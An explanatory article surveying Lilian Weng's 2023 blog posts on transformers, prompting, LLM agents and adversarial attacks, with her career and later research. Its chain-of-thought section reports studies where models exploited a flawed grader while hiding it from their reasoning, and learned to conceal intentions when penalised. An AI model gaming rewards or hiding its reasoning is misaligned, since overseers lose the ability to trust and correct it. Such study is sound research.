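# Lilian Weng's 2023 Lil'Log posts on transformers, prompting, agents and adversarial attacks

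## Lil'Log and Lilian Weng's work at OpenAI in 2023

Lil'Log is the personal blog of Lilian Weng, a machine-learning researcher who joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2018 and left it in November 2024. A few times a year she publishes a long survey of recent research there. Four of her surveys from 2023 deal with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They cover the design of these models, ways of instructing them, ways of building them into systems that act on their own, and the methods people use to attack them. By the blog's own estimates the four take 130 minutes to read, and many engineers and students used them as reference texts in the year after ChatGPT's release. (A fifth post from 2023, a nine-minute piece on making large models cheaper to run, falls outside this group.)

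### Origin and format

Weng started the blog in 2017, before she joined OpenAI and while she was still new to the subject. According to *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), she earned her doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington, where she studied complex networks and how information spreads through social networks. She then worked as a data scientist at Dropbox and as a machine-learning engineer at the lending company Affirm.

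Weng gave her reasons for the blog in *The power of continuous learning*, a 2022 interview on OpenAI's website. She had come to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) rather late and thought of herself as a "newbie". She was amazed that researchers could train a model to learn an algorithm that a programmer would once have had to design. She read so many papers that she could no longer keep them in order, so she started the blog to organise her notes. She also believed that the best way to learn something is to make sure you can teach it correctly and clearly. She had not expected the blog to become popular with other researchers, and said she felt honoured whenever someone thanked her for it.

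The posts still read like study notes. In the June post on agents, Weng (2023) goes through published methods one at a time, explaining each in one or more paragraphs and giving its formula if it has one. Eleven of the post's thirteen figures are credited to the paper or web page she took them from. Nine of its 18 numbered references first appeared as preprints (papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review) between February and May 2023, so much of the work it covered was less than five months old in late June. The post ends with a citation for itself, in plain text and in the format that bibliography software reads, so that anyone writing a paper can cite it much as they would a journal article.

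The posts are not peer-reviewed. Weng thanks ChatGPT for helping her draft the June post's section on memory. In *Welcome to Lil'Log*, on the front page, she jokes that readers can tell how much ChatGPT was involved in a post from the number of grammar mistakes. She gives her own opinions mostly in asides and in a short list of difficulties at the end of the June post.

She also revises old posts. She made six dated additions to her January 2019 survey of language models, the last in November 2021, to cover newer models such as GPT-3. The January 2023 post on transformers is a rebuilt version of a 2020 post and is about twice as long. None of the four 2023 posts opens with a dated addition, so each can reasonably be read as describing its field as of the month she published it.

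### Terms the posts take for granted

Weng writes for people who already know the field, and she uses a handful of terms with little or no explanation.

A **large language model (LLM)** is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Once trained, it can answer questions and follow instructions. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

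A **token** is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call models that write this way autoregressive, and Weng's post on prompting covers only these models.

The **context window** is the number of tokens a model can process at once. If the window holds 4,000 tokens and a conversation has reached 5,000, 1,000 of them have no influence on the next prediction unless other software stores them and returns them to the window when they are needed.

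A **prompt** is the text that a person or program gives a model to obtain an output. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Weng opened her oldest post on language, from October 2017, with a simpler way to represent words. Each word is a list with a 1 in its own position and a 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of three words, "cat" would be (1, 0, 0), "kitten" (0, 1, 0) and "truck" (0, 0, 1). The distance between any two of these lists is √2, so distance does not reflect meaning. In a learned embedding, "cat" and "kitten" end up near each other and "truck" further away, and a program can find related texts by searching for nearby lists.

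**Fine-tuning** continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the weights.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training moves the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. At the start of her October post, Weng names RLHF as one way OpenAI built safe default behaviour into its models.

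All four posts involve the distinction between changing a model's weights and changing only its input. The January post is about network design. The other three are largely about how people can steer a model that someone else has trained, connect it to tools or get around its safety training.

### Her job when each post appeared

Weng wrote the first two of the four posts before she became head of OpenAI's Safety Systems, the team that brought together the company's work on the safety of its deployed models, though people commonly describe all four as written while she held that role.

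Weng spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI in robotics, on a team that taught a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. From the beginning of 2021 she led a team called Applied AI Research, and she described that as her job in an interview OpenAI published on 23 December 2022, five weeks before the transformer post. She wrote in her farewell note to the company that she changed jobs after the release of GPT-4, when OpenAI asked her to build a single safety team. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, more than six weeks after the transformer post.

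The prompting post is harder to place, because it came out on 15 March, the day after GPT-4. But a survey of that length takes more than a day to write, so she must have done most of the work in her old job. She also seems to have still held that job when the post appeared. On 21 March the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) recommended the post and wrote that she "leads applied research at OpenAI". Willison did not work at OpenAI and may have been repeating an older description, so his note would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with her own account.

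In late September 2023, about a month before Weng published her post on adversarial attacks, the press described her as OpenAI's head of safety systems.

No dated evidence establishes Weng's role at OpenAI in June, when she published the agent post. She gives no job title in the post. In her farewell note, she places the new task after GPT-4's release but gives no month, and 凤凰网 is no more exact. She may already have been running Safety Systems, still putting it together, or still leading applied research.

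| Post | Date (2023) | Reading time | Subject | Weng's documented job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer Family Version 2.0 | 27 January | 45 min | Variants of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs | Head of Applied AI Research (interview with OpenAI, December 2022) |
| Prompt Engineering | 15 March | 21 min | Steering a model through its prompt | Head of applied research (Willison, 21 March) |
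| LLM Powered Autonomous Agents | 23 June | 31 min | Systems in which an LLM plans, remembers and uses tools | Not settled |
| Adversarial Attacks on LLMs | 25 October | 33 min | Inputs that make a model misbehave, and defences against them | Head of safety systems (press reports, late September) |

Weng's two jobs overlapped more than their titles suggest. When OpenAI asked which projects made her proudest, she named several on language model safety, all from her time in applied research. Her team had built test data to measure how readily a model produces hateful, sexual or violent text. It had also drawn up a detailed classification of unwanted content and trained a classifier to detect such content and give the reason for flagging it, and it was working on ways to make unsafe outputs less likely. Weng had also worked on social bias in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which at one stage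 drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. She and her team designed a method to reduce the bias and a procedure for people to check the results.

In the same interview she called alignment and safety the most urgent challenges in AI. Alignment means getting a system to do what people want, and she suggested that the two problems might to some extent be one, a matter of "controllability or steerability". Twelve weeks later, she opened the prompting post by describing the goal of prompt engineering in similar terms, as "alignment and model steerability". The March post thus reflects safety concerns she had before she held a safety title.

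### A personal blog and a company

Lil'Log is Weng's personal blog, not an OpenAI publication. She began it before she joined the company, publishes it on her own site and continued writing it after she left. When she wanted to publish similar material under OpenAI's name, she wrote a separate text. In June 2022 she added a note to an earlier post, on training very large models across many processors, saying that she and a colleague had written a shorter and improved version for OpenAI's blog. The note still appears in the listing that includes *The Transformer Family Version 2.0* (Weng, 2023).

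In June Weng cites two products from her employer, OpenAI, as good examples of models using outside software in practice: ChatGPT plugins and function calling. She gives them two sentences in a long survey that mostly covers work by university groups, other companies and independent programmers, and she says nothing there about OpenAI's plans. The October post opens in a different tone, with Weng writing as "we", expressly including "my team at OpenAI", about the effort that had gone into making models behave safely by default. The passage is fair evidence that the team regarded attacks on deployed models as its responsibility.

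Weng's 2023 posts survey published papers, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI did internally. She presumably knew of unpublished work there that she could not discuss on a personal site, and a method's appearance on Lil'Log does not mean that OpenAI used it. The posts are much better evidence of what a senior researcher at the company thought worth reading that year, and of how she thought the research fitted together.

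### After 2023

OpenAI made Weng vice president of research and safety in August 2024. She announced her departure three months later, writing that she was ready to reset and explore something new. Safety Systems had grown to more than 80 people by the time she left, according to 凤凰网. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with researchers including Weng.

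Weng left that company in July 2026. Within days, the technology news site The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that she would lead a team working on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could play a growing part in improving later generations of AI.

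Earlier that month she had published a Lil'Log survey on the same subject, "Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement". A harness is the software around a model that handles its planning, workflow, context and storage. Weng argued that the harness is a more realistic starting point for self-improvement than a model rewriting its own weights.

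## The posts on transformers and prompting

Weng's January and March posts deal with the same limit from two sides: the context window is finite, and every extra token costs computation.

She calls the January post a superset of *The Transformer Family*, the April 2020 survey it replaced, though it omits a passage on extra training objectives for models that work letter by letter. She also corrected an error in the 2020 post, which grouped BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with GPT as "decoder-only", meaning a network that writes text one token at a time. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once.

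### How attention works and what it costs

Inside a transformer each token is a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's list by three tables of learned weights to get three new lists. The query represents what the token needs from other tokens, the key is what the model compares with those queries, and the value is the information the token can pass on. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V, the formula is:

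softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply every query by every key (QKᵀ). Each pair of tokens gets one score, which is high when query and key match well.
2. Divide the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, and without this step a single token would often take almost all the weight.
3. Apply softmax, which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
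4. Use the weights to take an average of the values.

In "The cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might have scaled scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "because" (ignoring the other words). Softmax raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total. So 67% of the new information for "it" comes from "cat", 24% from "slept" and 9% from "because".

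Each layer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own weights, and joins the results. Different heads can pick up different relations between words. In models that write text, a mask stops each token from using the tokens after it.

The heavy computation comes from the first step. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores per head and layer, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion. The mask makes about half of these scores unnecessary, but a text 100 times as long still needs 10,000 times as many.

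### The remedies in the January post

Much of the post is a catalogue of ways around this cost, or around the fixed window that results from it.

Some designs give the model a memory. Transformer-XL, from 2019, cuts a long text into segments and keeps the internal results from the previous segment, so that tokens in the current one can use them. Each layer reaches one memory length further back than the layer below, so with a memory of 512 tokens and 12 layers, information can travel about 6,000 tokens. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (*Memorizing Transformers*, 2022) instead stored the keys and values of past tokens outside the network and looked up the closest matches for each new query. Weng reports that their model kept improving as this store grew to 262,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens stored, a small model predicted text as well as a standard one with five times as many trainable weights.

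Other designs change how a model represents word order. Attention alone ignores order, so a model needs an extra signal to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The original transformer added a pattern of numbers to each token based on its position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The product of a query at position i and a key at position j then depends on position only through the distance j − i, so position affects tokens 3 and 5 in the same way as tokens 103 and 105. (Weng writes in one sentence that the method rotates keys and values, but her formula correctly has keys and queries.) ALiBi is simpler and lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Its inventors trained a model on texts of 1,024 tokens and ran it on texts about twice as long.

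The largest group of methods reduces the computation in attention itself by calculating fewer scores. In Longformer, most tokens attend only to a window of neighbours, while a few chosen tokens attend to everything. With 512 neighbours on each side, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 100 million scores instead of ten billion. Reformer sorts queries and keys into buckets so that similar ones usually land together, and compares only those in the same bucket. Linformer uses a low-rank approximation, compressing the keys and values for the whole text into a fixed, much smaller number of rows before it computes scores.

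Finally, some designs vary the amount of computation with the input. CALM, a 2022 method, lets a model stop partway through its layers once its confidence in the next token is high enough. CALM's best measure of confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop earlier for some tokens than for others.

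### What later models kept

The leading American companies publish little about the design of their strongest models, so the best evidence comes from models with downloadable weights. Among those, RoPE is clearly the most widely used of the methods Weng catalogues. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models all use it.

Sparse attention took longer to reach leading models. The *‘sparse Transformer’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes two prominent papers from 2025, the report on DeepSeek-V3.2 and a paper on "native" sparse attention, which a model uses from the start of its training. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small extra module uses little compute to score every earlier token, and full attention then runs only on the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. This resembles Reformer, except that the model learns what to select. The compute needed for scoring still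 grows with the square of the length, so DeepSeek has made the quadratic part much smaller without removing it.

Built-in memory is still mostly a research subject. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, still describes retaining long-range context as a critical limitation of transformers. Varying the number of layers per token has not become standard either, though models now vary their computation by writing out more or less reasoning instead.

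Weng left out two things that later proved very important. She deliberately excluded the first, "mixture of experts", from her table of notation. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. She had already written about it in a 2021 post on training large models, to which she added a newer routing method in March 2022. But a reader of the January post alone would have missed a design that DeepSeek and many others later adopted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

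FlashAttention's absence from the post's references is harder to explain, since it had come out in May 2022, eight months earlier. It computes ordinary attention exactly, but in blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory, so the hardware never stores the full table of scores. It still computes the same number of scores, but runs much faster and needs far less memory. This weakened the case for many of the approximations in the post, because developers could handle much longer texts without losing accuracy.

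### Prompting and alignment

Weng defines prompt engineering as ways of communicating with an LLM to steer its behaviour without changing its weights. She calls it an empirical science, with results that vary a lot between models. She also links it to alignment, which makes sense for most users, since they have only the prompt to bring a model's behaviour closer to what they want. One of her examples is asking for an answer "in language that is safe for work".

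She was less impressed by the research. In a self-described "personal spicy take", she writes that some papers on the subject are "not worthy 8 pages long", because a sentence or two can explain the trick and the rest is benchmarking. She would have preferred a shared set of tests. The literature kept growing, and Latent Space's *The Ultimate Guide to Prompting* later put it at more than 1,600 papers. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) supports her complaint, describing earlier analyses of prompts as often specific to one task or focused on particular properties.

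The simplest method in the post is to state the task and nothing else, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting adds some solved examples, such as three film reviews labelled positive or negative, before the review to be judged. This often works better, but the examples take up room in the context window, and their choice and order can move accuracy from near chance to near the best known result. Zhao and colleagues (2021) traced much of this instability in GPT-3 to three biases:

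- Majority label bias: if most of the examples are positive, the model leans towards "positive".
- Recency bias: the model tends to repeat the label of the last example.
- Common token bias: the model prefers words that are frequent in general.

Their correction is to replace the review with "N/A", see what probability the model gives each label, and divide its predictions for real reviews by those baselines. Suppose the model gives "N/A" 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative. If it then gives a real review 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative, the corrected scores are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, so the answer becomes "negative".

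### Chains, votes and trees

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In one of Weng's examples, Marty cuts 100 centimetres of ribbon into 4 equal parts and each part into 5, and the problem is to find the length of each final piece. The steps are 100/4 = 25 and then 25/5 = 5. The prompt can contain solved problems with their reasoning, or just the words "Let's think step by step". Weng reports that the gains were largest on complicated problems and with models of more than about 50 billion weights.

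Self-consistency adds a vote. The software draws several chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness, and keeps the most common answer. Suppose each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each sample had only a 40% chance of being right, voting would lower accuracy to 32%. Real samples come from one model and often share its mistakes, so they are not independent, and the gain in practice can be smaller. Learn Prompting's *The Prompt Report* describes a comparison of six prompting methods on ChatGPT, using a broad question set called MMLU. Chain of thought with solved examples did best, and self-consistency helped surprisingly little.

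Tree of Thoughts explores several possible next steps at each point instead of following one line of reasoning to the end. The model is prompted to judge which partial solutions look promising, and a search program extends those. The paper dates from May 2023, two months after Weng's March post, so she must have added the passage later, without the dated note she usually gives. Its figure has the same caption as the one before it, which also suggests a quick insertion.

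### Searching for prompts and using tools

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) uses a model to write prompts. Given pairs of inputs and correct outputs, the model generates instructions that might connect them. A program tests each instruction on a set of cases, keeps the ones that score best and has the model generate variations. Other methods directly adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, much as training adjusts weights, instead of using readable words.

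Retrieval puts outside information into the prompt. In an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues (2022), software took 20 pages from a Google search, split them into six-sentence paragraphs and gave the model the paragraph most similar to the question. Answers were better when the evidence came before the question than after it. The model still did much worse on questions about events after its training data ended, even with fresh search results in the prompt. Weng suspected a conflict between the retrieved text and what the model had learned in training.

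Toolformer, which Meta researchers published in February 2023, goes beyond prompting and trains a model to use tools such as a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. A model first inserts possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software runs them. The researchers then keep a call only if it makes the text that follows easier to predict. They measure this with the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next words a low probability:

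(the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with a call but no result) − (the loss with the call and its result) > a set threshold

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with no call, 1.9 with a call but no result, and 1.2 with both. The improvement is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, so the call is kept if the threshold is 0.5. Comparing with an empty call checks that the tool's answer, rather than the call alone, lowered the loss. Fine-tuning on the remaining calls then teaches the model when to use a tool, without anyone labeling thousands of examples by hand. Toolformer could not feed the output of one tool into another. Weng addresses this limit in her next post, on agents, through methods such as ReAct.

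### Who taught from the posts

In his recommendation, Willison called the prompting post an "extremely detailed introduction" to the field. A data-science book club based a set of slides on it, *From Prompt Engineering by Lilian Weng*. The slides follow her definition closely but put a question mark after "science". Slides from one university course refer students to the post for advice on choosing examples. The transformer surveys were used more as reference works. The online guide *Primers • Transformers* lists "The Transformer Family" among its learning materials, and another tutorial adopts the notation of the 2023 version.

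### Models trained to reason

The March post also describes STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes chains of thought for problems with known answers and researchers fine-tune it on the chains that reach the correct answer. STaR was an early form of the training that would make some of the post's advice unnecessary. From late 2024, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others released models that had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These models write a long chain of thought without being asked to.

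Tests in 2025 found that some older prompting tricks do little to help reasoning models. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling these models to think step by step brought little or no gain on hard science questions and made them slower. DeepSeek's researchers reported in January 2025 that few-shot examples consistently made their R1 model perform worse, and advised users to just describe the problem. Retrieval and tools have remained more useful, because they can give a model facts it has never seen and could not get by reasoning.

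Weng returned to the subject on 1 May 2025. Weng (2025), in *Why We Think*, explains chain of thought as a way to buy computation. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it writes. A model with 10 billion weights that answers in a single token therefore spends about 20 billion operations, and one that first writes 500 tokens of reasoning spends about 10 trillion. Hard problems can get more tokens than easy ones. (Her version of the formula for mixture-of-experts models has a slip: it divides by the fraction of experts in use, where it should multiply.)

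The post also reassesses several methods from 2023. Weng writes that drawing many samples and choosing among them is the most widely adopted way to improve results with extra computation at the time of use. Tree search did less well. DeepSeek's team tried a form of it for R1 and gave up, partly because language offers far more possible next moves than chess. Asking a model to check its own work can turn right answers into wrong ones unless it gets outside feedback, such as software test results. Extra thinking time closes small gaps on easy and medium questions but helps much less on hard ones, so it does not replace a good base model. RTInsights' *Why Thinking Time is Integral to AI* recommended the post to a business audience in July 2025.

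The largest change from the March post is the attention Weng gives to whether a chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer. She describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models in environments where the grader rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought can teach it to leave them out while it continues to cheat. Weng advises developers to be very cautious about training on the chain of thought directly, or to avoid it altogether.

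## The post on autonomous agents and its use as teaching material

Most of the methods in the March post end once the model has written an answer. In June 2023 Weng wrote about agents, systems in which an LLM chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools. Public interest was high because of AutoGPT, a program released that spring. It gave a GPT model a goal and told it to work without asking the user for help.

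Weng describes the LLM as the agent's "brain" and adds three components:

- Planning: the agent splits a large task into smaller goals and reviews its past actions to correct mistakes.
- Memory: the agent keeps recent information in the context window and older information in a store it can search.
- Tool use: the agent calls outside software for information or abilities that the model lacks.

### Planning, acting and trying again

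The simplest way to split a task is to ask the model for a list of subgoals. Weng also counts chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts as planning. LLM+P, a method from April 2023, uses conventional planning software instead. The model translates the problem into a formal language, the planner finds a plan, and the model translates the plan back. This works only if someone has already written a formal description of the domain, which is common in some kinds of robotics and rare elsewhere.

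A plan made in advance can fail when the agent meets something unexpected. ReAct, a 2022 method, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought in plain words and then an action, which is a command to a tool. Software runs the command and adds the result to the prompt as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Suppose a teacher asks an agent what it would cost to take 28 pupils and 3 teachers to a museum. The agent has a web browser and a calculator.

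| Cycle | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the ticket prices. | Open the museum's ticket page | Children £6, adults £10 |
| 2 | A class may get a group rate. | Open the page for schools | Pupils £4, one teacher free for every ten pupils |
| 3 | 28 pupils give two free places, so one teacher pays. | Calculate 28 × 4 + 10 | 122 |

The answer is £122. An agent that acted without writing thoughts might have used the prices on the first page and answered £198. Weng reports that ReAct did better than a version without the thoughts on questions that required looking up facts and on simulated household and shopping tasks.

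Reflexion, from March 2023, adds a way to learn from a failed attempt without changing the model's weights. After each action, a rule stops the attempt if it has gone on too long without success or if the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same observation. Reflexion calls this repetition "hallucination", a word that usually refers to made-up facts. If the museum agent kept reopening an empty page, the rule would end the attempt.

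The model then writes a short reflection, such as "The ticket page has no group rates, so try the page for schools". Its prompt includes two examples of failed attempts, each with a good reflection. The software keeps up to three reflections in the prompt for later attempts. Reflexion needs a signal of success or failure. A game or a software test can provide one, but nothing in the museum example would show that £198 is wrong.

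Two other methods in the post train a model to improve on earlier attempts. Chain of Hindsight fine-tunes the model on several answers to the same prompt, ordered from worst to best and accompanied by people's comments, so that it learns to continue the series with a better answer. Algorithm Distillation applies a similar idea to the record of an agent getting better at a task. Both methods change the model's weights, so they were of little use to people building agents on another company's finished model.

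### Memory and retrieval

Weng compares an agent's memory to a person's in the part of the post that ChatGPT helped her draft.

| Type | In a person | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory memory | Impressions that last up to a few seconds | Embeddings of raw input, such as text or images |
| Short-term memory | About seven items, for 20 to 30 seconds | What the model can use from its context window |
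| Long-term memory | Facts, events and skills, for days to decades | An external store of embeddings |

The external store holds each note together with its embedding. To find the notes that bear on a question, software computes the question's embedding and takes its inner product with the embedding of each note. That means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose the question "What do schools pay?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds three notes:

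- "Pupils in groups pay £4", (0.8, 0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- "The coach leaves at nine", (1, 0): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60
- "Two pupils are allergic to nuts", (0.8, −0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

The first note scores highest, so the software copies it into the prompt.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and comparing a question with every note in a large store is slow. Weng describes five methods that give up a little accuracy for a lot of speed. One of them, FAISS, groups similar notes into clusters. If a million notes form 1,000 equal clusters, the software can compare the question with the 1,000 cluster centres and then with the 1,000 notes in the closest cluster. That takes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million, but it misses the best note if that note is in a neighbouring cluster.

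In the essay *Language agents*, the computer scientist Yu Su calls Weng's comparison with human memory plausible but open to improvement. Human long-term memory is highly interconnected and includes all of a person's knowledge of language, so Su thinks a model's weights resemble it more closely than a searchable store does. The store is better suited to recent facts and the agent's past experiences. Su's version explains more, because an agent with an empty store still knows a great deal from training.

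### Choosing and calling tools

A reliable tool does not help if the model uses it badly. Weng describes an experiment with MRKL, a 2022 design in which an LLM sends each question to the most suitable "expert" module. A model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, had more trouble with sums described in words than with sums stated explicitly, because it often failed to pick out the right numbers to enter.

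HuggingGPT, from March 2023, uses ChatGPT to coordinate other AI models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. If a user uploads a photo and asks for a spoken description, the system works in four stages:

1. Task planning: ChatGPT splits the request into describing the photo and reading the description aloud. It gives each task a type, an ID number and its inputs, and notes that the second task depends on the first.
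2. Model selection: ChatGPT chooses a model for each task from a list of descriptions, as in a multiple-choice question.
3. Task execution: the chosen models run, and the system records their results.
4. Response generation: ChatGPT summarises the results for the user.

Weng notes that the many calls to models make the system slow, that it needs a long context window, and that ChatGPT's output and the outside services need to be more stable.

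API-Bank, from April 2023, tests tool use with 53 tools, including a search engine, a calendar and smart-home controls. It has 264 dialogues with 568 tool calls. The first level tests whether a model can decide when to use a given tool, call it correctly and respond to the result. At the second level, the model must also find the right tool and learn to use it from the documentation. At the third, it gets a vague request, such as booking a trip, that may take several calls.

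### The case studies

ChemCrow gives an LLM 13 tools designed by chemistry experts and has it follow the ReAct format. An LLM grader rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 nearly equal, but human experts who checked the chemistry rated ChemCrow far higher. Weng suggests that a model without deep expertise in a field may be unable to recognise its own mistakes. This is also a problem for Reflexion-style agents whenever the model must judge whether its own attempt succeeded.

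Boiko and colleagues built an agent that could design and carry out chemistry experiments. When they tested it for misuse, it accepted 4 of 11 dangerous requests. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it shows that the safeguards of the time were unreliable.

Park and colleagues placed 25 simulated characters, each run by an LLM, in a small virtual world inspired by the game The Sims. Each character has a written record of its experiences. The software chooses which memories to put in the prompt by scoring them on relevance, recency and importance, with the model rating importance. It also periodically gives the model the 100 latest observations. The model writes the three most important questions about them and then answers the questions, which gives the character more general memories. The characters passed on news, remembered earlier conversations and organised a party. Weng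 called the experiment "super fun". The researchers designed the characters to be believable, so the experiment is weak evidence that an agent could do useful work.

### Her three limits in 2026

Weng ended the post with three limits of the agents she had seen: short context, weak long-range planning and unreliable text interfaces.

The limit on context length has eased the most. AutoGPT's instructions included a warning that the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words. The June post is roughly 11,000 tokens long, too much for the standard version of GPT-4 at the time, which accepted about 8,000. Several leading models now accept a million tokens. Agents on long jobs can still fill a context window of that size, so developers need ways to shorten or store old material.

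Planning is harder to assess. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with 82% if each step were 99% reliable. If the 95% reliable agent could catch and fix half its errors, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Weng complained that LLMs were bad at such repairs and struggled to change a plan after an unexpected error.

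METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier data showed the horizon of leading models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. GPT-4, the model behind many of the agents of 2023, has an estimated horizon of about four minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 14.5 hours. A task that takes a person a full day nearly always involves unexpected errors, so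 agents have become much better at recovering from them.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

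A 50% success rate is also too low for most practical uses. At 80% success, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about one hour. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute, the horizon at 80% would be about 4.7 hours. The lower figure suggests that the model failed on some fairly short tasks because of what they required, and the 20-step calculation cannot account for such failures.

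Judgement seems to be one such requirement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but on the research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

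Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks also exaggerate what agents can do in everyday work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap is plausible because real projects have unclear goals and no automatic grader. Weng's second limit now applies mainly to such work, and much less to long tasks with a clear test of success.

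The third limit concerned the text that passes between a model and its tools. Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code was for reading the model's output, because a misplaced bracket could stop the program. Formatting is now largely a solved problem. In the tutorial *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph*, from LangChain, a company that makes software for building LLM applications, the model requests a search through a standard tool call. A second model judges the result in a fixed format with one field, "yes" or "no", and the tutorial needs no code of its own to interpret free text.

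Weng's worry that models might not follow instructions has held up better. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. To guard against attacks, the LangChain tutorial also tells the model to ignore instructions in the documents it retrieves, which an earlier version did not do.

### LangChain and other teaching uses

LangChain's documentation is the clearest evidence of how widely people have used the June post. For years, the company's beginner tutorials on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or answering questions from retrieved text, have used "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents" as their sample text. LangChain used it in a JavaScript guide by May 2024 and in *Build a Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) App* for Python. The 2026 versions for both languages still use it.

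The current Python tutorial splits the post into 1,000-character pieces that overlap by 200 characters and stores their embeddings. For each question, the software retrieves the two closest pieces. The sample question, "What is task decomposition?", is about the planning part of Weng's scheme, and many developers have learned retrieval by asking it.

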